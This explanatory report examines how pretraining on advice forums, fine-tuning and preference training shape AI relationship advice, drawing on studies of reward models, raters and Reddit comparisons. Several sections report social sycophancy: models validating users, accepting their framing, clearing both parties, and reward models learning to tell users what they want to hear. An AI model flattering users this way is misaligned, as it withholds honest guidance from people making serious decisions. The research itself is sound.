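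Each model should also score pairs of replies to the same message, one recommending leaving and the other talking, with as much shared vocabulary as possible. Brazilek and Dunn learned this when two apparent effects in an earlier version of their experiment nearly vanished after they matched the vocabulary of the training passages. The models had mostly become familiar with certain words. A model trained on advice threads might likewise give "red flag" a higher probability without being more inclined to recommend a break-up.

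#### Repeating the test after post-training

The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same example answers and repeat all the measurements. They should do this once with ordinary examples and once with the relationship examples removed, since an example answer about a jealous husband would teach the models a norm directly. Further preference training would bring the models closer to real assistants.

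If the versions then gave similar advice but still differed in how many controlling husbands they wrote about, post-training would have replaced the forum's norms but not its base rates. If both differences disappeared, the forum's influence on finished assistants would probably be small, at least for models of this size. Larger models might differ, as they did on the colors of fruit, so the experiment should use at least three sizes and check whether the effect of the advice threads grows or shrinks with size.

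## What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

Preference training shifts the probabilities that a model already gives to different answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for its ideal result:

tuned probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The reward is the reward model's score for that answer to a particular message. β sets how strongly rewards count, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The formula follows from training that raises the average reward while penalizing the model more the further it moves from its starting point. Real training only approximates this result.

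### What reweighting does to a piece of advice

Suppose a base model answers a message about a jealous husband with "leave" 60% of the time and "talk to him" 40% of the time. The reward model scores "talk" 1 point higher, and β is 1. "Leave" keeps its weight of 0.60, while the weight of "talk" rises to 0.40 × e, or 1.09. Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives "leave" a probability of 36%.

Training multiplies the odds of "leave" against "talk" by a factor, just as a selection step on a forum does. Here the odds start at 1.5 and the factor is 0.37 (e⁻¹), so the result depends on the model's starting odds as well as on the reward.

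| "Leave" before training | After, if "talk" scores 1 point higher | After, if "talk" scores 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 5% |
| 60% | 36% | 17% |
| 90% | 77% | 55% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

This calculation doesn't measure how often leaving is the right decision or how common controlling husbands are. The 1-point lead means only that raters preferred "talk" in about 73% of comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically record the message, the candidate answers and which answer the rater preferred. Raters' beliefs about how common controlling husbands are can affect their choices, but the training doesn't compare those beliefs with a survey.

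The formula also shows that if two answers get the same reward, preference training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose 75% of the model's "leave" answers and 25% of its "talk" answers assume that the husband is controlling, and raters don't react to this assumption. Before training, 55% of all answers make it. Afterwards 43% do, because fewer answers say "leave". Within each kind of advice, the assumption is as common as before. The overall share has fallen by 12 points without anyone judging whether it was too high, and raters with different preferences could have raised it.

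### Example answers set a model's stances

Fine-tuning on example answers usually comes before preference training, so the "base" probabilities in the formula are those of the fine-tuned model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage changes a model's stances. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. At many points during training, the models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration, abortion and family life. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed, and the researchers agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample of 100.

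On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The models had evidently picked up the stances in the training examples. Among examples on the tested topics, about 72% of WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

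Much of this neutrality was reluctance to answer. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed several sides. An assistant that learned to avoid taking sides on break-ups could therefore still overestimate how many husbands are controlling, and its neutral answers wouldn't reveal this error.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training on two popular datasets, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO) does not, and SimPO is a simpler version of DPO that doesn't involve comparison with the starting model. The researchers describe the further changes in stance as minimal. Most were, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

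Most changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such comparisons does little to reward one stance over another, so the starting proportions change little. The same would happen with advice if raters mostly compared two versions of "talk to him" and picked the friendlier one.

Google's models show a similar pattern at full scale. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on ethical dilemmas, refusals and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The researchers caution that this may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini. None of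 the tests measured stances on relationships.

These results seem to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that a model's cognitive biases depend more on its base model than on its fine-tuning data, but the two studies measured different things. Example answers about immigration usually show a stance openly, while few example answers deal with anchoring or other errors of reasoning. A mistaken base rate may be more like an error of reasoning, because an answer can rely on it without stating it.

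Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing fine-tuning examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. If developers deleted every example answer that says "leave him", the model might therefore still tend to say it.

### When preferred and rejected answers disagree

Preference training can change a model's stances a lot if the answers in each comparison take opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers on the preferred side for the smallest Llama model, which had first been fine-tuned on WildChat.

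| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Non-traditional relationships, support | 0 | +21 | +1 |
| Non-traditional relationships, oppose | +4 | +20 | +1 |

The same preference comparisons had almost no effect with PPO and a very large effect with DPO. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and the model moved further when the researchers weakened this penalty. SimPO stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once the gap reaches a set margin.

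On relationships, the topic closest to everyday advice, even DPO changed the share by only about 20 points. When the training favored opposition to non-traditional relationships, supportive answers also became 18 points more common, because the model gave far fewer neutral answers. Comparisons that consistently favor one side can therefore make a model more opinionated in both directions. Raters who always chose "talk" over "leave" might change an assistant's advice greatly or hardly at all, depending on the developer's training method.

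### When training exaggerates a majority

A model can also become more one-sided than its training examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used Pew survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built eleven sets of examples in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set, using fine-tuning alone or followed by further methods.

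On questions the examples had covered, training exaggerated the imbalance in the examples for every model and pair of groups. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority in the examples, but less strongly. We would expect some exaggeration if a model always gives its single best answer, but the pattern remained when the researchers looked at the full probabilities instead.

Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in their examples. Many current assistants also reason first, so the exaggeration may be weaker in them. However, the experiment used survey questions with fixed options, not requests for advice. If the result carries over to advice, and 60% of the example answers about jealous husbands recommend leaving, an assistant that answers without reasoning first would recommend leaving more than 60% of the time.

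Liu and colleagues also tested how to remove a model's preference. They started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that almost always did. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples brought every version to an even split. DPO with balanced comparisons left the versions close to where they had started, and correcting the most extreme ones took a clear majority of comparisons favoring the other side. The reweighting formula predicts this, because balanced comparisons give neither side a higher reward and so don't change the starting odds. A developer therefore could not rely on a balanced panel of raters to correct a skew inherited from forums.

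Smaller models that learned from a trained model's answers to ordinary tasks also acquired its preferences, even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often use machine-written example answers, so an assistant could pick up another model's norms about relationships from examples on unrelated topics.

### How helpfulness training can erode earlier values

Ordinary helpfulness training can weaken values that a model learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on about 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions and summarizing text, and another on the same number of programming examples. A Gemini model then scored the answers to two sets of moral questions.

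| Model | Animal welfare, English | General moral reasoning, English | General moral reasoning, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 58% | Not tested |
| After helpfulness examples | 36% | 46% | 52% |
| After programming examples | 65% | 72% | 51% |

The copy trained on programming kept its concern for animals, so fine-tuning in itself didn't cause the loss. Seawell and colleagues suggest that skills from similar domains compete for the same internal representations. Helpfulness examples are closer to moral questions than code is, so they may overwrite more of that concern. Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning and different helpfulness data gave the same ranking, although both copies scored much lower.

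The English test of animal welfare had only 30 questions, and the study used one model and one judge. The difference in general moral reasoning disappeared when the researchers added questions in Malay and Hindi. Style may also explain part of the result. If the helpfulness examples taught the model to answer briefly, it would have had less room to mention an animal's interests, even if it gave them the same weight.

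The extra training on animals was also tiny compared with pretraining. A norm learned from a few thousand texts just before post-training is probably easier to displace than one learned from forum threads, novels and newspapers over trillions of tokens. The study shows that developers can weaken a norm without intending to, but it doesn't show how much of a forum's influence would survive post-training.

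### What reward models inherit

The base model can affect the final advice a second time, through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models keep some of the original model's preferences. They gave 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", to ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer, rather than sampling a few answers.

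Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively higher scores to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier study of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love". Before any post-training, the Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

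To test whether more human preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Llama-based model came to score words such as "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher, while the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher.

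More data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to substantially reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. A model based on Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another research team differed strikingly even after more than 630,000. That team used a method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

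One-word answers are very different from advice, and nobody has tested whether a reward model that favors "freedom" also favors leaving a partner, or whether one that favors "love" also favors staying. The formula shows what would happen if they did. Suppose raters' choices justify a 1-point lead for "talk", but the reward model has kept a 0.4-point tilt towards "leave" from its own base model. The lead shrinks to 0.6 points, and the tuned assistant outputs "leave" 45% of the time instead of 36%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model couldn't correct this error, because the error is in the reward.

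Reward models can also learn things from raters that developers didn't intend. OpenAI has trained reward models on millions of human judgments. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models pick up quirks of the labeling process and unintended biases, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user asked about a quarrel with their partner, a sycophantic answer would favor the user.

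### Whom the raters represent

Collecting preferences is much like running an opinion survey, since someone chooses the participants, asks them questions and combines their answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare the two and find that preference collection falls well short of survey standards. A pollster such as Pew defines the population it wants to describe and samples from it. D'Alonzo and colleagues found weaknesses in how developers define that population and combine the ratings, and in whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Developers also instruct raters on what good behavior is, then filter out or average away their disagreements, so the resulting norm comes partly from whoever wrote the instructions.

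Developers disclose little about their preference data or the people who provide it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) examines what several of them have published. For the early Gemini models, Google stated that it considers diversity in gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include collecting preferences. The survey found no figure for how much preference data Google collected. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether raters are older than forum posters, more often married, or more cautious about break-ups.

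*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an openly documented and more carefully collected dataset of comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers asked participants to judge by their own opinion, whereas many other projects impose an external set of rules. But a commercial vendor recruited the participants, so they aren't a random sample of their countries. Participation was also unequal, as on the forums. The median person completed 26 conversations, and a few completed many more.

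Even a representative panel would be of limited use if its members had no settled views on the questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having held an opinion beforehand. In two preference datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency biased the results instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with a minute to decide whether a stranger should leave her husband may well be making up an opinion too, although the study didn't test advice of this kind.

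In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models survey questions and had them score each answer. Elle converted the scores to percentages, much as the formula converts rewards to probabilities, and compared them with real people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with participants overall in one international dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the model.

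The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. On 493 questions from Pew's surveys, including some on personal relationships, the average correlation between the models' rankings of 60 American groups by closeness of match was 0.67. They best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Instructing the models to take a particular group's view didn't reliably change this.

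These rankings don't show that Southerners wrote the preference data. When a reward model scores all the options similarly, its scores convert to nearly equal percentages, which resemble the answers of a divided group. Some groups may therefore match well because their members disagree with one another, not because the reward model favors their views. The models are also several years old, and rating survey answers is different from rating advice.

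### A taste for familiar answers

Raters may share one preference whatever their backgrounds, a liking for text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and measured how probable each answer was under a large base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The researchers described the reward as

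reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An α of zero would mean that familiarity made no difference.

Putting this reward into the reweighting formula raises the base probability to the power of 1 + αβ. With α at 0.57 and β at 1, the exponent is 1.57. If raters consider "leave" and "talk" equally good, a base model's 60% for "leave" then becomes 65%. With β at 10, it becomes 94%. These figures are only an illustration, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, not the probability of a whole answer. Still, they show how an answer slightly more common in the training text could become nearly the only one, even though no rater thought it was better.

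This gives forum text another way to influence an assistant. If a base model has learned from advice forums that people usually tell posters with jealous husbands to leave, that advice is typical in the sense the researchers measured. Raters who like typical text would then make the assistant more likely to give it, even if they had never read the forums. But typical answers may also be better written or easier to read, so some of the effect could come from a reasonable preference for clear writing.

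Majority opinions can crowd out others even if raters don't favor familiar answers. Suppose a model starts with even odds of outputting "talk", and raters prefer "talk" in 73% of comparisons. With β at 1, the tuned model outputs "talk" 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 5, it outputs "talk" 99% of the time, and the view preferred in the other 27% of comparisons almost disappears. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes this to the form of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, and proposes splitting the penalty into two parts that developers can adjust separately.

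Studies disagree about which stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it, whereas Jang and colleagues found a steady loss across all of OLMo 2's post-training. In one test, all of a model's sampled answers after post-training had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the loss isn't inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than people do.

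A few thousand example answers can also create a habit by themselves. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A similar number of example answers that assume jealous husbands are controlling might have a comparable effect on advice, and a developer who had published the data could find them.

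Post-training changes which answer comes first but leaves some of the base model's variety available. Zhang and colleagues asked assistants for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single one. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. This fits the earlier finding that assistants can describe distributions better than they can reproduce them. But the recovered variety reflects the text a model learned from, so a list of replies with probabilities could reproduce the forum's proportions instead of those of real couples.

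### Correcting a model with survey data

Fine-tuning can also target frequencies directly if the training data contains them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys and the share of each group that chose each answer. The model receives a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and is trained to match its probabilities for the answers to that group's shares.

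The method uses essentially the same penalty as pretraining, so it also pulls the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training data. But here those proportions come from a sample that researchers designed to represent the population.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on Pew questions left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein error for 22 groups. "Before" is the error with the best prompt they tried.

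| | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, after | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, before | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before this training, the small model was hardly better than an even split. Training reduced its error on Pew questions from 0.173 to 0.106, closing about half the gap to the error of a real sample. It was also then more accurate than the untrained model with ten times as many parameters. The improvement carried over to another organization's survey and to groups that weren't in the training data, so memorized answers can't explain all of it.

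A simpler correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the percentages it gives. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that converts a model's estimates into ones closer to real survey answers. If a model regularly put 60% on an option that 25% of people chose, for example, the regression would lower such estimates. Across 15 models and three surveys, this improved the match in 94.8% of settings tested, by 16.3% on average, but the estimates for some groups became worse. One to ten known distributions were sometimes enough to fit the regression.

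The regression may work largely by removing extreme estimates. Before the correction, the average match for five leading models ranged from 54% to 86%, depending on the model and the way of asking. Afterwards, it ranged from about 83% to 88%. Because the models ended up almost equally accurate, the correction probably pulled all their estimates towards a typical split between the options. That helps with an average question but doesn't show a developer how one group differs from another.

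Both methods were tested on opinions, mostly about public issues. A developer could apply them to behavior by training on Pew's figures for secret phone searches and on surveys about control and abuse. The model would probably give more accurate percentages when asked. Whether it would also write better replies to worried wives is unknown, since models can state one frequency and write as if another were true. The developer could connect the two by adding example answers in which the survey figures determine how much the model asks before recommending anything.

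Survey data also has to describe the people who ask an assistant for advice, not American adults in general. A developer could take a random sample of users who ask about a jealous husband, including those who would never post on a forum, and invite them to answer a confidential survey about their relationship. Those who declined might differ from those who took part. The invitation could also endanger a woman whose husband reads her phone.

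## How model advice compares with forum advice

A popular prediction is that chatbots trained on Reddit will tell people to break up. In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Samuel James argues that commenters on Reddit's relationship forum mostly recommend ending the relationship, that AI companies train on Reddit, and that chatbots repeat their training text. He concludes that someone who asks a chatbot about divorce will get the answer Reddit users would give. He adds that chatbots tend to please the user, which would favor break-up advice further if that is what people on Reddit like to hear.

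This argument leaves out the other text in the training data and all of post-training. But researchers can easily test the prediction by giving a chatbot real forum posts and comparing its replies with the commenters'. So far, the models' replies have been much less favorable to leaving than the commenters'.

### Break-up advice from four models

In January 2026, van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice to four inexpensive models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google, GPT-4.1-nano from OpenAI, Ministral 8B from Mistral, and a version of DeepSeek V3. The models received the text of each post without its title or any instructions, so the replies reflect their default behavior. He compared each reply with the top comment on the same post. His main measure is

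leave ratio = leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

Leave words include "break up", "divorce", "dump" and "run". Stay words include "communicate", "compromise", "forgive" and "couples therapy". A ratio of 0.58 means that leave words are somewhat more common than stay words, not that 58% of comments recommend leaving.

| Measure | Top comments | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
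| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where commenters agreed on leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Confident words as a share of confident and hedging words | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Therapy terms per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Phrases permitting action, per phrase of validation | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

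The last row compares phrases that give permission, such as "you can leave", with phrases that validate, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard". Commenters mostly used phrases that give permission, while the models mostly used phrases that validate.

The woman's husband times her shopping, and the top commenter told her to plan how to leave him. GPT-4.1-nano's reply described "a really challenging dynamic", called her frustration understandable, and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. If her husband is as controlling as he sounds, that conversation could make things worse for her.

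The models identified warning signs in such posts, using terms like "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as commenters did, but they seldom recommended leaving. Van Nuenen calls this "recognition without authorization". Most of the exceptions came from DeepSeek. When a woman wrote that her boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his apartment, DeepSeek's reply ended with "RUN". GPT-4.1-nano's reply thanked her for her honesty, analyzed the relationship under numbered headings, and raised the possibility of reconsidering it only at the end.

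### Do models respond to clearer cases?

On 153 posts, at least 70% of the comments that met van Nuenen's length and score requirements contained leave-oriented language. Many of these posts were about abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. The gap between the models and the commenters was wider on these posts. Van Nuenen argues that it would have been narrower if the models' caution reflected real uncertainty, and he concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models get, however clear the situation is.

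His figures support a weaker conclusion, that the models responded to the clearer cases but from a much lower starting point. The four models' average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on these 153, while the commenters' rose from 0.58 to 0.87. Both increased by about half, so the models stayed at slightly more than half the commenters' level.

Van Nuenen's choice of posts also widens the gap. He picked posts whose comments were full of leave words, which guarantees a high ratio for commenters but not for models. If he had picked the posts on which the models used the most leave words, the gap would probably have been smaller. Agreement among commenters also doesn't necessarily mean that a situation is severe. Controlling behavior was the topic of 28% of the chosen posts but only 8% of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences were much rarer than usual. Van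 Nuenen acknowledges that commenters may agree most when a story fits a familiar script.

A second comparison avoids this problem by using the models' own categorization of the posts. Van Nuenen had the four models sort every post into 70 categories, and all four chose a category related to harm for 891 posts. On these posts, the leave ratio was 0.64 for commenters and 0.39 for models. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where no model chose such a category.

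This is better evidence that the models hold back even when they recognize harm. But the sorting was a separate task, and a model that labels a post as harmful there may not give the harm the same weight when it writes advice. The harm categories also include fairly mild cases. The commenters' ratio on these 891 posts was only slightly above their overall 0.58, so they evidently didn't think most of these posters clearly had to leave.

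### Asking for the forum's style

Van Nuenen also asked the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. This closed 38% of the gap in leave ratios and 48% of the gap in hedging. If the same held for all posts, the models' average leave ratio would rise from 0.30 to about 0.40. DeepSeek in particular picked up the forum's style and told one man "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano continued to hedge.

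The models had therefore learned something about how people on the forum give advice, even though they don't write that way by default. This would be expected if a model learns separate frequencies for different kinds of text, and it is evidence against the idea that these models are too weak to give direct advice.

Assistants often imitate a group badly even when they can describe it well, so the remaining 62% of the gap doesn't measure how much the models failed to learn. In the forum's style, the models' replies also became even more validating relative to how often they gave permission to act, and that gap grew by 77% instead of shrinking. A base model that continued real threads would better show what pretraining had taught it about the forum's advice, but van Nuenen tested only assistants.

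### What the comparison leaves open

Counting words can give the wrong impression of a reply's advice. "You should leave. Don't agree to couples therapy and don't forgive him" contains one leave word and two stay words, for a leave ratio of 0.33, although it clearly advises leaving. Long replies that list several options also contain words of both kinds. To check the measure, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favored leaving, they always agreed on which reply favored it more. The direction of the gap is therefore reliable, but not its exact size.

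The top comment is also an extreme standard because voters favor directness, and the average commenter's advice may be closer to the models'. The models were small and cheap, and larger ones may give different advice. Van Nuenen considers safety training a plausible cause of the models' caution, but he can't separate its effects from those of the pretraining mixture or of training a model to be a polite assistant.

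A model can recommend leaving less often than the forum does, yet more often than it would have without the forum's threads in its training data. If, to use invented numbers, a model trained without any advice threads had a leave ratio of 0.10 and the threads raised it to 0.30, the forum would have tripled the ratio, even though the model still recommended leaving less often than the commenters. The results refute the claim that chatbots simply repeat Reddit's advice, but they don't show that Reddit has no influence on what chatbots recommend.

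### Who gets the blame

Advice to leave can also criticize the person asking. One man wrote to r/relationship_advice that he resented having to pay most of the cost of a house because his girlfriend earned less. The top commenter called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved someone better. A model given the same post thanked him for sharing his feelings. The models may therefore be avoiding criticism of the user as well as advice to leave. r/AmItheAsshole is a better place to study criticism because its members say outright who was wrong.

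In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of tact social sycophancy, meaning that a reply protects the user's self-image too much. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for humans, and accepted the user's view of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. On 2,000 posts where r/AmItheAsshole had judged the poster to be at fault, models showed these behaviors 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did.

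An earlier version of the benchmark, presented in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), had a measure closer to break-up advice. It counted replies that suggested only ways of coping with a problem or thinking about it, and nothing that would change the situation. Models gave such replies 53% of the time and people 17%. In one example, a person wrote that their boyfriend kept lying about vaping. The human reply was "End it", while GPT-4o recommended open communication and professional help. A language model classified these replies by their meaning, so the result supports van Nuenen's without depending on his word lists.

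Comparisons with human replies can't show that the models are wrong, since a model that excuses a poster may just have more lenient norms than the forum. The ELEPHANT benchmark therefore also tests consistency. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. The models could answer only YTA (the poster is at fault) or NTA (the poster is not at fault). On average, the 11 models answered NTA to both sides in 48% of conflicts.

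This method is a clever way to avoid relying on the forum's norms, but it has weaknesses. A model that consistently blames nobody can only answer NTA twice. The retelling may also make the other party's behavior sound more reasonable than it was. And a high score can come from leniency towards everyone. A model that answered NTA at random 70% of the time, regardless of the story, would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts.

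### Newer models and consumer apps

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in April and May 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They submitted each story through the API, which is the interface developers use, and through the chatbot's ordinary app or website. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

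| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Through the API, three of the four models did much better than the earlier average of 48%. In the apps, those three cleared both sides about twice as often as through the API. Companies add instructions and other features to their apps, and some of these make the chatbot warmer. But Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the difference, or explain with any confidence why DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. Van Nuenen also used an API, so people who use an app may get softer advice than he measured.

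Klem and Peters also measured validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's view, but these results are less reliable because they depend on GPT-4o's classification of each reply, which often differed from people's. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o classified 53% as accepting the poster's view of the conflict, while two human readers classified 31% and 36% that way.

The models in this test used little or no reasoning before they answered, as far as the researchers could control it. Reasoning may help, since Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sided with both narrators less often. No published study appears to have used the leading models of 2026 to repeat van Nuenen's comparison of break-up advice.

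### How the wording changes the verdict

A model's verdict also depends on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small changes to the r/AmItheAsshole posts in their study and had four models judge every version. Changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changes when a model judges the same text twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's typical language, altered 24.3%.

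Flattery doesn't explain all of these changes. Across all posts, adding a statement of self-defense made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him.

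Models' judgments changed most when they were not asked for a verdict. In a sample chosen to have equal numbers of each kind of verdict, models put all the blame on the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to choose a label. When they received only the story, as a chatbot usually would, this fell to 9%, and another 21% of replies gave no verdict. Tests that require a label may therefore underestimate how lenient a model is in ordinary conversation.

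The gender of the people in a story also affects how models assign blame. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, rewrote 11,270 posts so that each had a version for every combination of male or female poster and male or female second party. The four models they tested cleared the poster in 75–96% of cases. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that the poster was blamed by 9–52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman had a larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. If a poster had a 10% chance of being blamed for how he treated a man, he would have a 23–51% chance of being blamed for treating a woman the same way.

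In one case, a man didn't want to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, and three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Earlier research found that r/AmItheAsshole also judges men more harshly, so the models could have learned this from the forum. They could equally have learned it from other text or in post-training, and the experiment can't show which.

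### Agreement falls when people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models judged each disguised r/AmItheAsshole dilemma repeatedly. The paper compares how often a model found the poster's behavior acceptable with the share of commenters who did. The two figures were close when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the difference for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 percentage points, because those models usually still answered "acceptable".

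Much of this follows from models giving the same answer every time. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 percentage points when 95% of people agree and by 45 when 55% do. The result therefore shows that a user with a difficult case may never learn that people disagree about it, even if they ask several times, but not that models misjudge such cases.

The models' reasons also varied less than people's. Their ten most common values accounted for 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Oddly, models often appeal to autonomy when they give verdicts but rarely tell anyone that they are free to leave. This may be because a verdict is only about whether an act was acceptable, while advice could lead to an act with serious consequences.

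### What flattering advice does to people

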